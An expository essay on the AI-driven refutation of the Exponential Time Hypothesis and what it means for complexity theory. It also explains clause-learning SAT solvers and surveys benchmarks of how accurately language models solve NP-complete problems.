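Researchers had long known how to beat exhaustive search. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm, published by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer in 1985, whose running time is proportional to the length of the formula times 1.618ⁿ, or about 2⁰·⁶⁹ⁿ. This is much faster than exhaustive search, but still exponential. Under ETH, researchers could keep lowering the 0.69, but not all the way to zero.

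On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation the next day in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, producing 14 million tokens (word fragments). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The notation 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ means that the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n as n grows. The algorithm also counts a formula's solutions, which is harder than deciding whether there are any. Both companies wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

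Myhrvold had expected the boundary of hard problems to give people endless work. AI models did the central work here, though Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof (Cook 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). They credited themselves with its main ideas and ChatGPT with extensive help.

#### What the new bound means

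Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For clauses of any fixed length, the number of steps is at most a polynomial in the size of the formula multiplied by

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

Apart from the constant in the O, the exponent is n multiplied by log log n / √(log n). This factor tends to zero as n grows, because a number's square root eventually grows much faster than its logarithm, so no constant c can satisfy ETH. But the factor falls extremely slowly because it depends on the logarithm of n. This table uses base-2 logarithms and sets the constant in the O to 1.

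| Variables (n) | log n | log log n | √(log n) | Factor multiplying n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 10⁶ | 19.9 | 4.32 | 4.46 | 0.97 |
| 10¹² | 39.9 | 5.32 | 6.31 | 0.84 |
| 10²⁶ | 86.4 | 6.43 | 9.29 | 0.69 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 | 8.38 | 18.2 | 0.46 |

At 65,536 variables, the bound is no better than exhaustive search. At a million variables, it reduces the number of steps from about 10³⁰¹⁰⁰⁰ to about 10²⁹¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still far too many to carry out. It improves on the 1985 algorithm only above about 10²⁶ variables, and a computer could not store a formula of that size.

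The algorithm is even less practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the choices in OpenAI's paper that the version achieving the bound above tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe have about 80. Szeider also checked the statement that OpenAI had verified in Lean and found that it correctly expresses the intended result for a slightly weaker bound.

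The discovery has so far made no difference to solving limited cases exactly or finding good-enough solutions, though later researchers may find more practical versions. For example, a company that used a solver to plan deliveries in September 2026 had no reason to replace it in November.

### Which hardness results lost support?

ETH mattered mostly because theorists used it to prove that other problems were hard. They also used a stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), according to which the saving over exhaustive search shrinks to nothing as clauses get longer. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too.

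One of the results that lost its premise concerns cliques, which are groups whose members all know one another. At a party with n guests, we can look for a clique of k people by testing every group of that size, which takes roughly nᵏ steps. If ETH were true, no algorithm could do fundamentally better when k is large. Another result, by Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk, concerned counting the edits needed to turn one string of text into another. The textbook method takes time proportional to the square of the length, and they had shown that no method could be substantially faster unless SETH was false. Fortnow stresses that the conclusions of such results may still be true. Nobody has found faster algorithms, but theorists have lost their main reason for thinking that none exist.

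This also bears on which models of the mind are tractable. The result about cliques implied that finding a clique is not fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the clique's size. Similar reasoning supported the belief that dominating set is not fixed-parameter tractable either, and that STRIPS planning is not when the parameter is the length of the plan. Those beliefs now rest more heavily on the fact that many people have looked for such algorithms and failed.

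The reductions in NP-completeness proofs are valid whether or not ETH is true. The best guaranteed running times for many other NP-complete problems have not changed. Fortnow notes that the best exact algorithm for the travelling salesman problem still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities. The best algorithm for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, still takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps.

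A better algorithm for 3-SAT would not necessarily improve all of these, even though every problem in NP reduces to it, because a reduction can greatly increase the number of variables. The obvious translation of the travelling salesman problem has a variable for every combination of a city and a position in the tour, which is 2,500 variables for 50 cities, before any that are needed to add up distances. To beat 2⁵⁰ steps, an algorithm for 3-SAT would have to reduce the exponent from 2,500 to below 50. Reductions carry over a polynomial-time algorithm, but not a modest saving in an exponent. The new bound is also far from what subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require. According to Fortnow, they would require solving 3-SAT in 2 to the power nᵒ⁽¹⁾ steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as the tenth root.

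P versus NP also remains open. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports lowering the probability he gives to P and NP being different from 97 to 95 per cent after ETH was disproved. He raised it to 96 per cent in late November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved that the classes VP and VNP differ. This is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, about formulas built from addition and multiplication. According to Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Aaronson wrote soon afterwards that a proof that P and NP differ "is not far".

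The case that approximation can be hard has become stronger. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on 6 October. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to guarantee an answer even slightly better than a standard technique provides. Suppose a host wants to divide feuding guests between two rooms to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best division, and guaranteeing any fixed improvement on that is NP-hard. As with approximate inference in Bayesian networks, though, the result rules out only a guarantee that covers every instance.

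Neither of the two arguments against general AI relied on ETH. The Ingenia theorem assumes only that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithms, and Naam's example of an exponential problem was the travelling salesman problem, which the new algorithm does not help with. If someone proves that P and NP differ, as Aaronson expects, the worst-case results behind both arguments will be better supported. A proof would not settle whether human behaviour is as hard to learn as a cipher, or whether an AI's most valuable tasks are among the worst cases.

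## Would a machine that solved NP-complete problems quickly be generally intelligent?

If the hardness of NP-complete problems does not rule out general AI, would removing that hardness be enough to produce it? Suppose that P equals NP and somebody has an algorithm for 3-SAT that is fast in practice as well as in theory (a running time of n¹⁰⁰⁰ is polynomial but useless). This algorithm would solve even the worst cases quickly, and some of the consequences look a lot like general intelligence.

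### Searching for proofs

Gödel (1956) described the most certain of these consequences in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, a letter written 15 years before Cook's theorem. No algorithm can determine in every case whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof, but a machine can determine whether it has a proof of n symbols by trying every possible proof of that length. Gödel asked how much faster a machine could do this. If it needed only about kn or kn² steps, for some constant k, it could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, "apart from formulating the axioms". Mathematicians would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further.

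There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, far too many to test as possible proofs. A machine that needed n² steps could search for a proof a million symbols long in 10¹² steps, which takes about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. Gödel thought such a machine was entirely possible.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that Gödel's question becomes P versus NP if we allow any polynomial in place of kn². Finding a formal proof of limited length is in NP because a computer can check the proof line by line, and it is also NP-complete. Aaronson considers P versus NP the most important of the seven Millennium Prize problems because a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would have an excellent chance of solving the other six, provided they have formal proofs of manageable length. In a comment on *Introducing some British people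 to P vs. NP*, Aaronson calls faster proof-finding an "uncontroversial" consequence of P = NP and says that some other consequences are more speculative.

An automatic prover of this kind would do a large part of a mathematician's job, but not the large part covered by Gödel's exception. Somebody else would still have to choose the axioms and decide which statements are worth proving. Difficult proofs also don't require such a machine, since AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 without one.

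### Learning by finding the smallest circuit

The argument about learning is broader, because people and machines can learn many abilities from examples. Fortnow (2009), in *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem*, wrote that if P equalled NP and the algorithms were fast, all learning tasks would become trivial, including vision and "language comprehension and translation". The method is a version of Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, it would produce a program that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs.

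1. Collect photographs and label each one "cat" or "dog".
2. Ask whether any circuit with at most s logic gates gives the right label for every photograph. This question is in NP, because we can check a proposed circuit by running it on each photograph.
3. Translate the question into 3-SAT and run the fast algorithm. Repeat with different values of s to find the smallest that works.
4. Recover the circuit by fixing one bit of its description at a time, asking after each whether a solution still exists.
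5. Use the circuit to label new photographs.

The last step relies on a theorem from Leslie Valiant's theory of learning. As Aaronson explains, a circuit that fits all the examples will probably be right about most new cases if the number of examples, m, satisfies

m ≥ (1/ε) × ln(|H| / δ).

|H| is the number of circuits under consideration, ε is the error rate we are willing to accept, and δ is the acceptable risk of ending up with a circuit that does worse than that. The examples must be independent random draws from the same source as the new cases, and at least one of the circuits must be always right.

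The proof puts an upper limit on the chance that any circuit with an error rate above ε gets all m random examples right. If ε is 1%, each such circuit does so with probability below 0.99ᵐ. Multiplying 0.99ᵐ by the number of circuits gives the limit.

About 10³⁰¹⁰ circuits can be described in 10,000 bits, which is enough for a few hundred gates. If we accept a one per cent error rate and a one in 1,000 risk of exceeding it, we need about 694,000 photographs. Descriptions ten times as long would need about ten times as many photographs, even though the number of circuits would rise to about 10³⁰¹⁰³. Looking for the smallest circuit therefore reduces the data we need.

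The theorem does not explain how to find the circuit, which can be as hard as breaking a cipher. The Ingenia theorem relies on that difficulty, and a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would remove it. With such an algorithm, Dr. Ingenia could find a short program that fits the examples of human behaviour whenever one exists, and the same search would recover the key to a cipher.

Engineers already get part of this benefit without needing P = NP. Fortnow's later article, *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible*, describes machine learning as an approximation to the search for the smallest circuit, and this approximation is good enough to recognise faces and translate text.

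### What the search would still need

The search needs a goal that a program can check. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, gives the example of composing symphonies as good as Mozart's. A fast algorithm would reduce this to writing a program that recognises great symphonies. It might also help write that program, by finding one that fits the judgements of hundreds of experts. However, Aaronson notes that we cannot determine mathematically how well that program would work.

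The search also needs enough data and someone to pose the problem. The six areas that Shapiro called AI-complete only partly meet these conditions.

| Area | What a fast search could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solving and search | Find timetables, circuit designs and proofs | Problems with no formal goal |
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | Derive conclusions from facts written in logic | Choosing the concepts and writing down the facts |
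| Learning | Fit a rule to many examples | Predicting cases unlike the examples |
| Vision | Name the objects in a photograph | Interpreting scenes that nobody has labelled |
| Natural language | Predict text | Checking whether a reply shows understanding |
| Robotics | Design a controller that works in a simulator | Making the simulator match the world |

Even when a goal is formally defined, a fast solver for NP-complete problems may not be enough to achieve it. In chess, a winning move must leave White with a good answer to every reply, then to every reply after that, and so on. There may be no short proof that a move wins, so Fortnow points out that P = NP would not necessarily give us a perfect chess program for boards of every size. It might give us a very good program, but we already have those.

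Aaronson thinks the most serious limit on this kind of learning is that it needs examples similar to the new cases. It describes how a student prepares for an exam by working through last year's questions, but not how Einstein predicted phenomena unlike anything yet observed. A circuit that fits 694,000 photographs of cats and dogs is not guaranteed to classify drawings of them correctly.

Natural language provides the strongest argument that a fast algorithm would be nearly enough. Text is abundant, and a program can check predictions of the next word automatically. The algorithm could search, within set limits on time and memory, for the program that gives the shortest total description of a library, counting both the program's length and the corrections needed wherever it predicts badly. Language models are programs too, so the program it found would do at least as well on this measure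 as any language model that ran within the same limits. That program might well be generally intelligent. But the intelligent machine would then be the program, not the algorithm that found it, and its breadth would come largely from the text and from somebody's choice of prediction as the goal.

In Aaronson's 2011 essay, Gil Kalai suggests that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist but be exponentially hard to find. A fast algorithm for NP-complete problems could find such a program only if a computer could check whether a candidate passed, but a person judges the Turing test. One could replace the judge with a million varied tasks that a computer can mark. The smallest program that passed them would probably do well on similar tasks, but whoever wrote the tasks would first have to cover the range of abilities that "general" implies.

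Fortnow doubts that we will ever achieve artificial general intelligence "in the strong sense", even if P equals NP. But the strong sense involves true comprehension or consciousness, and a machine could lack both and still be competent at the whole range of intellectual work. His doubt is therefore weaker support than it appears for the conclusion that solving NP-complete problems quickly would not be enough for general intelligence.

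### How a SAT solver works

No known algorithm is fast on every SAT formula, but today's solvers can solve some formulas exactly on a very large scale. Most modern SAT solvers use clause learning, which *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011) describes as storing the causes of failed assignments. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah published an early version of clause learning in 1996.

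*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) uses a formula with four variables and eight clauses to show how it works.

1. A or B or not C
2. not A or not B or C
3. B or C or not D
4. not B or not C or D
5. not A or not C or not D
6. A or C or D
7. not A or B or D
8. A or not B or not D

Each of the eight clauses rules out two of the 16 assignments, and no two clauses rule out the same one, so the formula has no solution. A solver can show this without trying all 16 assignments.

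Suppose it starts by guessing that A is true. This forces no other values, so it guesses that B is true as well. Clause 2 then forces C to be true, clause 4 forces D to be true, and clause 5 fails. Solver designers call this chain of forced values unit propagation.

The solver now traces the failure back to its cause. Clause 5 failed because A, C and D were all true. But D followed from B and C, and C followed from A and B, so A and B alone were enough to cause the failure. The solver records this as a new clause, "not A or not B".

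The solver then jumps back to the point just after the guess about A, where the new clause forces B to be false. *Backjumping is Exception Handling* (2020) explains that solvers choose the return point so that the learned clause immediately forces a value. Clause 7 now forces D to be true, clause 3 forces C to be true, and clause 5 fails again. This time the cause is A alone, so the solver learns "not A" and returns to the start.

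With A false, the solver guesses that B is true. Clause 8 forces D to be false, clause 6 forces C to be true, and clause 4 fails. The solver learns "A or not B", which forces B to be false. Clause 1 then forces C to be false, clause 6 forces D to be true, and clause 3 fails. There are no guesses left to undo, so the formula has no solution.

Clause learning saves more work in larger formulas. If the solver had guessed values for 20 unrelated variables between A and B, it would jump back over all 20 after the first failure. A simple backtracking program without clause learning could meet the same contradictions in each of the 1,048,576 combinations of those values before reconsidering A. However, every stored clause takes up memory and slows the search, so solvers also delete clauses, a practice that *Too much information* (2022) examines.

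The learned clauses also form a proof that another program can check. For instance, the program checks "not A or not B" by setting A and B to true and confirming that the values this forces lead to a contradiction.

### What solvers have done

Heule and colleagues used these methods to settle whether all the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither group contains a complete Pythagorean triple. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for an answer.

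The translation into clauses is simple. Each number gets a variable that is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses, one requiring at least one of the three variables to be true and the other requiring at least one to be false.

Heule and colleagues found that a division is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but impossible from 1 to 7,825. Anyone can check the first result in about a second, given a division that works. The second requires ruling out all of the roughly 4 × 10²³⁵⁵ possible divisions. After simplification, the formula representing the problem had 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. The program split it into a million parts, split those into billions of smaller ones, and finished in about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, and its discoverers describe proofs of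 this kind as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. The proof is correct, but it doesn't help people understand why the limit is 7,825.

Solvers for the travelling salesman problem have a similar record. In 2005 and 2006, the Concorde solver found the shortest tour of 85,900 locations in a chip-design problem from Bell Laboratories, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. The largest tour on real roads that anyone had proved optimal by 2025 visits 81,998 bars in South Korea.

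The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* shows that finding a good tour was much easier than proving that one was the shortest. Keld Helsgaun, who specialises in finding short tours, received the data on 10 December 2024 and within about an hour had a tour that turned out to be 0.09 per cent longer than the shortest. Helsgaun found an optimal tour the next day, although nobody yet knew it was optimal. The proof took until March 2025 and used roughly 44 years of computer time, spread over many processors.

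To prove that a tour is the shortest, Concorde solves an easier problem whose solutions don't have to be tours. It gives each link between two bars a value from 0 to 1 and requires the values at each bar to add up to two, because a tour arrives at each bar once and leaves once. Every tour meets this requirement, so the shortest solution cannot be longer than the shortest tour. But with three bars in each of two distant villages, that solution could be two separate triangles instead of a tour. Concorde therefore adds rules that every tour obeys, such as requiring the values of the links out of each village to add up to at least two. When adding rules stops helping, it splits the problem in two, according to whether the tour uses a particular link.

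Better methods made a large difference. A 2018 computation for 49,687 UK pubs needed 557,271 of these subproblems and about 250 years of computer time. The Korean computation needed only 2,121 subproblems, although the Waterloo team warns that this may have been luck.

### Breadth through translation

These programs are powerful but narrow. Concorde accepts a list of distances and returns a tour. Every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, and Fortnow lists uses for SAT solvers in circuit testing, computational biology, packaging design and financial trading, but somebody has to translate each problem into a formula first, because a solver given a question in English would report an error. The file for the eight-clause formula begins with "p cnf 4 8", which gives the numbers of variables and clauses, and clause 1 appears as "1 2 -3 0".

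People also contributed a good deal to the two records. Heule designed special rules for splitting the Pythagorean formula, and the team rejected a standard simplification because it would have interfered with those rules. The Waterloo team can solve a 2,141-stop tour by running Concorde with its default settings, but on the largest maps they adjust the method as they go.

A practical polynomial-time algorithm would make most of this tuning unnecessary and would solve formulas that today's solvers cannot. Someone would still have to translate each problem into a formula. If a university leaves out the clause that closes a hall on Fridays, the algorithm may schedule a Friday exam there and still solve the formula correctly.

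## How well do language models solve NP-complete problems by reasoning alone?

Unlike a SAT solver, a language model accepts a problem in English, and it can work towards an answer in written steps, called a chain of thought. In theory, it has the same worst-case limits as an ordinary computer. In tests, current models solve many small instances exactly and often find good-enough answers to larger ones, but become less accurate as the instances grow. Except for one GPT-5 score, the results below come from models that could not run code. In other benchmarks, such as *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), models answer with Python programs.

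### What a transformer can decide

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that read a sequence of tokens and produce the next one. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential operations it can do before it produces a token. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that a transformer that answers immediately probably cannot even decide in every case whether two points in a network are connected. Writing intermediate tokens before the answer helps because the model can read them back and use them as memory.

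Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with a polynomial number of reasoning steps can decide exactly the problems in P.

1. A transformer can imitate an ordinary algorithm by writing one token for each of the algorithm's steps. An algorithm that takes n³ steps needs about n³ tokens.
2. An ordinary computer can run the transformer. Producing t tokens from an input of length n takes time roughly proportional to t² + n², because each new token can depend on all the earlier ones. If t is polynomial in n, the running time is too.

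The first half applies to an idealised transformer. Its attention mechanism must give equal weight to every token it picks and none to the rest, and it must ignore the current token. The network must also be able to rescale chosen parts of its internal state separately. The second half assumes only that the network's arithmetic has limited precision.

If P and NP are different, no transformer with a polynomial number of reasoning steps can decide 3-SAT correctly for every formula. The same is true of polynomial-time algorithms on ordinary computers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, explains that transformers with no limit on the number of steps can imitate any algorithm, including exhaustive search.

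These results do not rule out a model that solves every small instance correctly. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a wide enough transformer can imitate any circuit with T gates in T reasoning steps. For 3-SAT with ten variables and 43 clauses, such a circuit could test all 1,024 assignments, which takes about 44,000 clause checks.

But the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. A model that got each check right 99.99 per cent of the time would have about a one per cent chance of getting all 44,000 right, although many errors would not change the answer.

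### An honest search at two sizes

The pigeonhole problem shows how quickly a written search can grow. Suppose four pigeons each need their own hole but there are only three holes, so the problem has no solution. Written as a formula, it has 12 variables, one for each combination of a pigeon and a hole, and 22 clauses.

To prove this by search, we can put pigeon 1 in hole 1 and pigeon 2 in hole 2. That leaves only hole 3 for pigeons 3 and 4, which is a dead end. If we move pigeon 2 to hole 3, only hole 2 is left for them, which is another dead end. Pigeon 1 therefore cannot be in hole 1. Putting it in either of the other two holes also leads to two dead ends, so the search ends after six.

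With eight pigeons and seven holes, the formula has 56 variables and 204 clauses, and the same search reaches 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2, or 5,040, dead ends. If describing each dead end takes 30 tokens, the small search takes 180 tokens and the larger one about 151,000. A search with 11 pigeons and ten holes would take about 109 million.

Clause learning does not help much on these formulas. When Verma (2026) ran the clause-learning solver Glucose on them in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, the number of contradictions it met rose from 7 at 12 variables to 7,100 at 56.

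Anyone who recognises the problem can skip the search, because eight pigeons do not fit into seven holes. Verma's experiment suggests that a model can depend on something like this recognition. Llama 3.3 70B correctly called all five standard pigeonhole formulas, for three to seven holes, unsatisfiable. Verma then renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, which changes neither the answer nor the length of the shortest proof of this kind. The model's accuracy fell to 6.7 per cent, so its earlier answers cannot have come from a reliable search. Llama 4 Maverick got all the standard formulas wrong, so not all models show this effect.

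### Results from 2026

The newest models are good at finding valid but suboptimal answers. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) gave nine models 69 mathematical construction problems. One is to build the largest possible network in which each point has at most four links and any two points are at most five links apart. A program checks each answer and compares it with a reference construction. The best possible answers are apparently unknown, so the exam tests whether models can find good enough answers to open problems rather than solve standard NP-complete ones exactly.

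Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than any other model. At its high effort setting, it gave valid answers to all 69 problems, using at most 128,000 output tokens on each. No model beat a published record. On the 30 problems that have one, Astra's answers averaged 76 per cent of the record's quality. On one problem, for example, its network had 203 points, while the best published one has 364.

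*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested exact solving by 12 slightly older models on 329 problems of 39 types, including graph colouring, vertex cover and finding large cliques. Each model had to give a solution or state that none existed. The table shows how often some of the models were right about whether a solution existed, and how often their whole answer was correct.

| Model | Right about existence | Whole answer correct |
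|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 66.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.8% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.2% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.8% | 42.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 18.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without extended reasoning, often said that a solution existed but gave an invalid one. It would have ranked second in this table if the test had scored only yes/no answers.

These percentages understate how well models do on typical instances, because Pati and colleagues kept only problems that at least one leading model had failed. On an easier set of 266 problems, the leading models scored between 72.6 and 87.6 per cent.

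Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas. They found that the models had very limited ability to solve them, particularly above 25 variables. That is still five times as many variables as in the formulas Franco and colleagues gave people, who had less than two minutes for each.

Many of the models tended to call every formula satisfiable, which earns a high score when most of the formulas are satisfiable. Zhang, Chen and Chen therefore created pairs of nearly identical formulas, one with a solution and one without, and gave credit only if the model was right about both. Always answering "satisfiable" gets half of the individual formulas right but none of the pairs, while random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right on average. On 2-SAT, which is in P, several reasoning models did very well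 on this measure even with more than 50 variables.

Results like these go out of date quickly, and a limit of roughly 25 variables may no longer apply to the newest models. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on 20 kinds of logic puzzle. Many such puzzles are NP-complete in their general form, and *Wataridori is NP-Complete* (2026) lists Sudoku, Slitherlink and Nurikabe among them. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none of the benchmark's puzzles, and OpenAI's o3 solved 3 per cent in early 2025. Success rates rose steeply from about November 2025.

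### Earlier benchmarks

NPHardEval (Fan et al., 2023) was an early attempt to organise such tests by complexity class. It has three tasks from P, three that are NP-complete and three that are NP-hard. The NP-complete tasks are yes/no versions of the knapsack problem, the travelling salesman problem and graph colouring. A model can guess the answer to a yes/no question, so later benchmarks usually ask for the solution itself.

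*GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on six hard network problems, including the travelling salesman problem, vertex cover and finding the largest clique. Each problem had 500 small and 500 large networks, taken from real data such as flight routes and friendships. Depending on the problem, the small networks had 4 to 9 or 4 to 14 points, and the large ones had 10 to 20 or 15 to 30. A program sorted the answers into best possible, valid but not best, invalid and missing. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model.

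| Answer | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 47.8% | 7.2% |
| Valid but not best | 26.6% | 44.7% |
| Invalid | 25.5% | 47.0% |

The model found almost no exact solutions on the larger networks, but about half of its answers were still valid. A valid answer may not be good enough, since any two people who know each other form a clique, however large the best one is. On four problems in P, the same model's accuracy fell much less, from 82.2 to 58.7 per cent, although network sizes differed between problems.

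In *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a generator for 25 NP-complete problems at ten levels of difficulty. They tested ten models on 12 of the problems, with 90 instances per level. Every instance had a solution, and the model had to find one. On 3-SAT, the accuracy of most of the models available online fell from at least 80 per cent at the easiest level to nearly zero at the hardest. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, fell most slowly but still ended at 15 per cent or less.

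Yang and colleagues emphasise that their benchmark can reduce advanced models' accuracy to below 10 per cent. This is partly by design, because they calibrated the difficulty levels so that models would solve more than 90 per cent of instances at level 1 and fewer than 10 per cent at level 10. The models' ranking and the way their accuracy falls across the levels are more informative.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models. Its hardest set of problems contains ten tasks, including satisfiability, where the formulas have only three to eight variables. On this set, o3 scored 61.8 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.2 per cent. GPT-5 scored 71.7 per cent, but its results include tool use.

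The effect of problem size on accuracy varied by task. Models typically solved 80 to 90 per cent of four-by-four Sudokus but fewer than 10 per cent of nine-by-nine ones. On graph colouring, the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS fell only from 100 to 77 per cent as the networks grew from 12 to 40 points. On puzzles where letters stand for digits, its accuracy rose from 78 to 90 per cent as the words got longer, perhaps because longer words give more clues.

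Srivastava and colleagues describe all ten tasks as NP-complete, but this is wrong for at least two of them. Finding the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest operations is in P. The Tower of Hanoi, which is also central to the dispute over the 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, can be solved by a simple known procedure without any search, so a model that fails with many discs has failed to carry out a long list of moves.

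### Are the same instances hard for models and solvers?

Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest for search programs near the critical ratio of clauses to variables. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is also true of language models, using about 5,000 formulas with one to ten variables and up to 110 clauses. In one version, each variable was a dish, and each clause was a person who would be satisfied if the restaurant served one of the dishes they liked or left out one they disliked. The model had to choose a menu that satisfied everyone or report that none existed.

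GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well on formulas far from the critical ratio but fell to about 10 per cent accuracy near it. Always answering "no solution" would probably have scored better there, because about half of the formulas near that ratio have no solution. DeepSeek-R1 also did worse near the ratio, but it was still more accurate there than the other models were on formulas far from it.

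The other models did better on formulas with many solutions, while the number of solutions had little effect on R1's performance. Hazra and colleagues conclude that R1 had learned to search to some extent, whereas the others relied on statistical patterns. The formulas were small enough for a person to solve with pencil and paper, so the test provides little evidence of how well R1's search would work on larger ones.

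In random formulas, however, difficulty for a solver varies with the number of clauses, which a model can detect without searching. Verma separated difficulty from clause count by using two families of unsatisfiable formulas with almost the same number of clauses per variable. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose reached a median of 5,550 contradictions on one family and 117 on the other.

If models struggled with the same formulas as solvers, they should have done better on the second family. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 did, by 20 and 17 percentage points, but Llama 4 did 32 points worse. These models answered only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", and they were not the strongest of their time. Still, the result suggests that a model's errors are not reliable evidence that it has reached the hard instances of an NP-complete problem. Franco and colleagues found a much more consistent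 relationship between computational difficulty and performance in people.

The structure of a problem helps predict a model's errors. Hong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure*, extracted the variables and constraints from problems in seven benchmarks and used them to predict the success of four models, including GPT-6 Luna. Given one correct and one incorrect response, their best method rated the correct one as more likely to succeed about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the best earlier method and 50 per cent for guessing. The improvement is modest, and much of what makes a problem hard for a particular model remains unexplained.

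### Why models get the answer wrong

An accuracy score does not show whether a model failed because it searched badly or because it ran out of tokens. In Zhang's exam, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.9 at medium effort but 43.7 at high effort, where 32 of its 69 responses used up the 128,000-token budget. Verma found that one reasoning model reached its 16,384-token limit on all 28 random unsatisfiable formulas it attempted, although these were the easiest unsatisfiable formulas for Glucose. A larger budget might have changed these results.

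Srivastava and colleagues try to avoid this problem by leaving out instances whose answers would not fit within the token limit. They estimate that the 255 moves for the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi take 3,060 tokens, but this excludes the reasoning. For most NP-complete problems, the answer is much shorter than the search for it. A solution to a 50-variable formula is only 50 values, so checking that the answer fits does little to ensure that the model has enough tokens for the search.

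Models also stop reasoning before they have to. Yang and colleagues found that token use rises with difficulty and then falls. In one failed attempt, R1 decided to "make an educated guess" because of the time it had already spent. In another, on a vertex cover problem with 40 points, it avoided checking every link because that "would be time-consuming". Hazra and colleagues also saw R1 end searches with some branches unexplored.

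Only the written reasoning reveals errors of method and bookkeeping. Hazra and colleagues compared R1 and GPT-4o on a ten-variable formula that both wrongly called unsatisfiable. GPT-4o set variables to satisfy each clause in order and never revised an earlier choice, a method that cannot show that a formula has no solution.

R1 used a suitable method, setting forced values and backtracking, but lost track of its work. At one point it treated a variable as still set after undoing the choice that had set it. In other cases it overlooked a clause, for instance by considering only 47 of 48. These examples show that such errors happen, but not how often. The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer.

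Models can wrongly claim that a solution exists or that none does. Pati and colleagues found that some models failed to find a solution and then claimed there was none. They could detect this error because a solver had already determined whether each instance had a solution. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues is less suitable for studying these errors, since all its instances have solutions.

On 3-SAT, models seem to make the opposite error more often, calling unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. In Verma's test on random formulas, Llama 4 was right about every satisfiable formula and wrong about every unsatisfiable one, as it would be if it always answered "satisfiable". "Unsatisfiable" is also harder to justify, because it requires ruling out every assignment.

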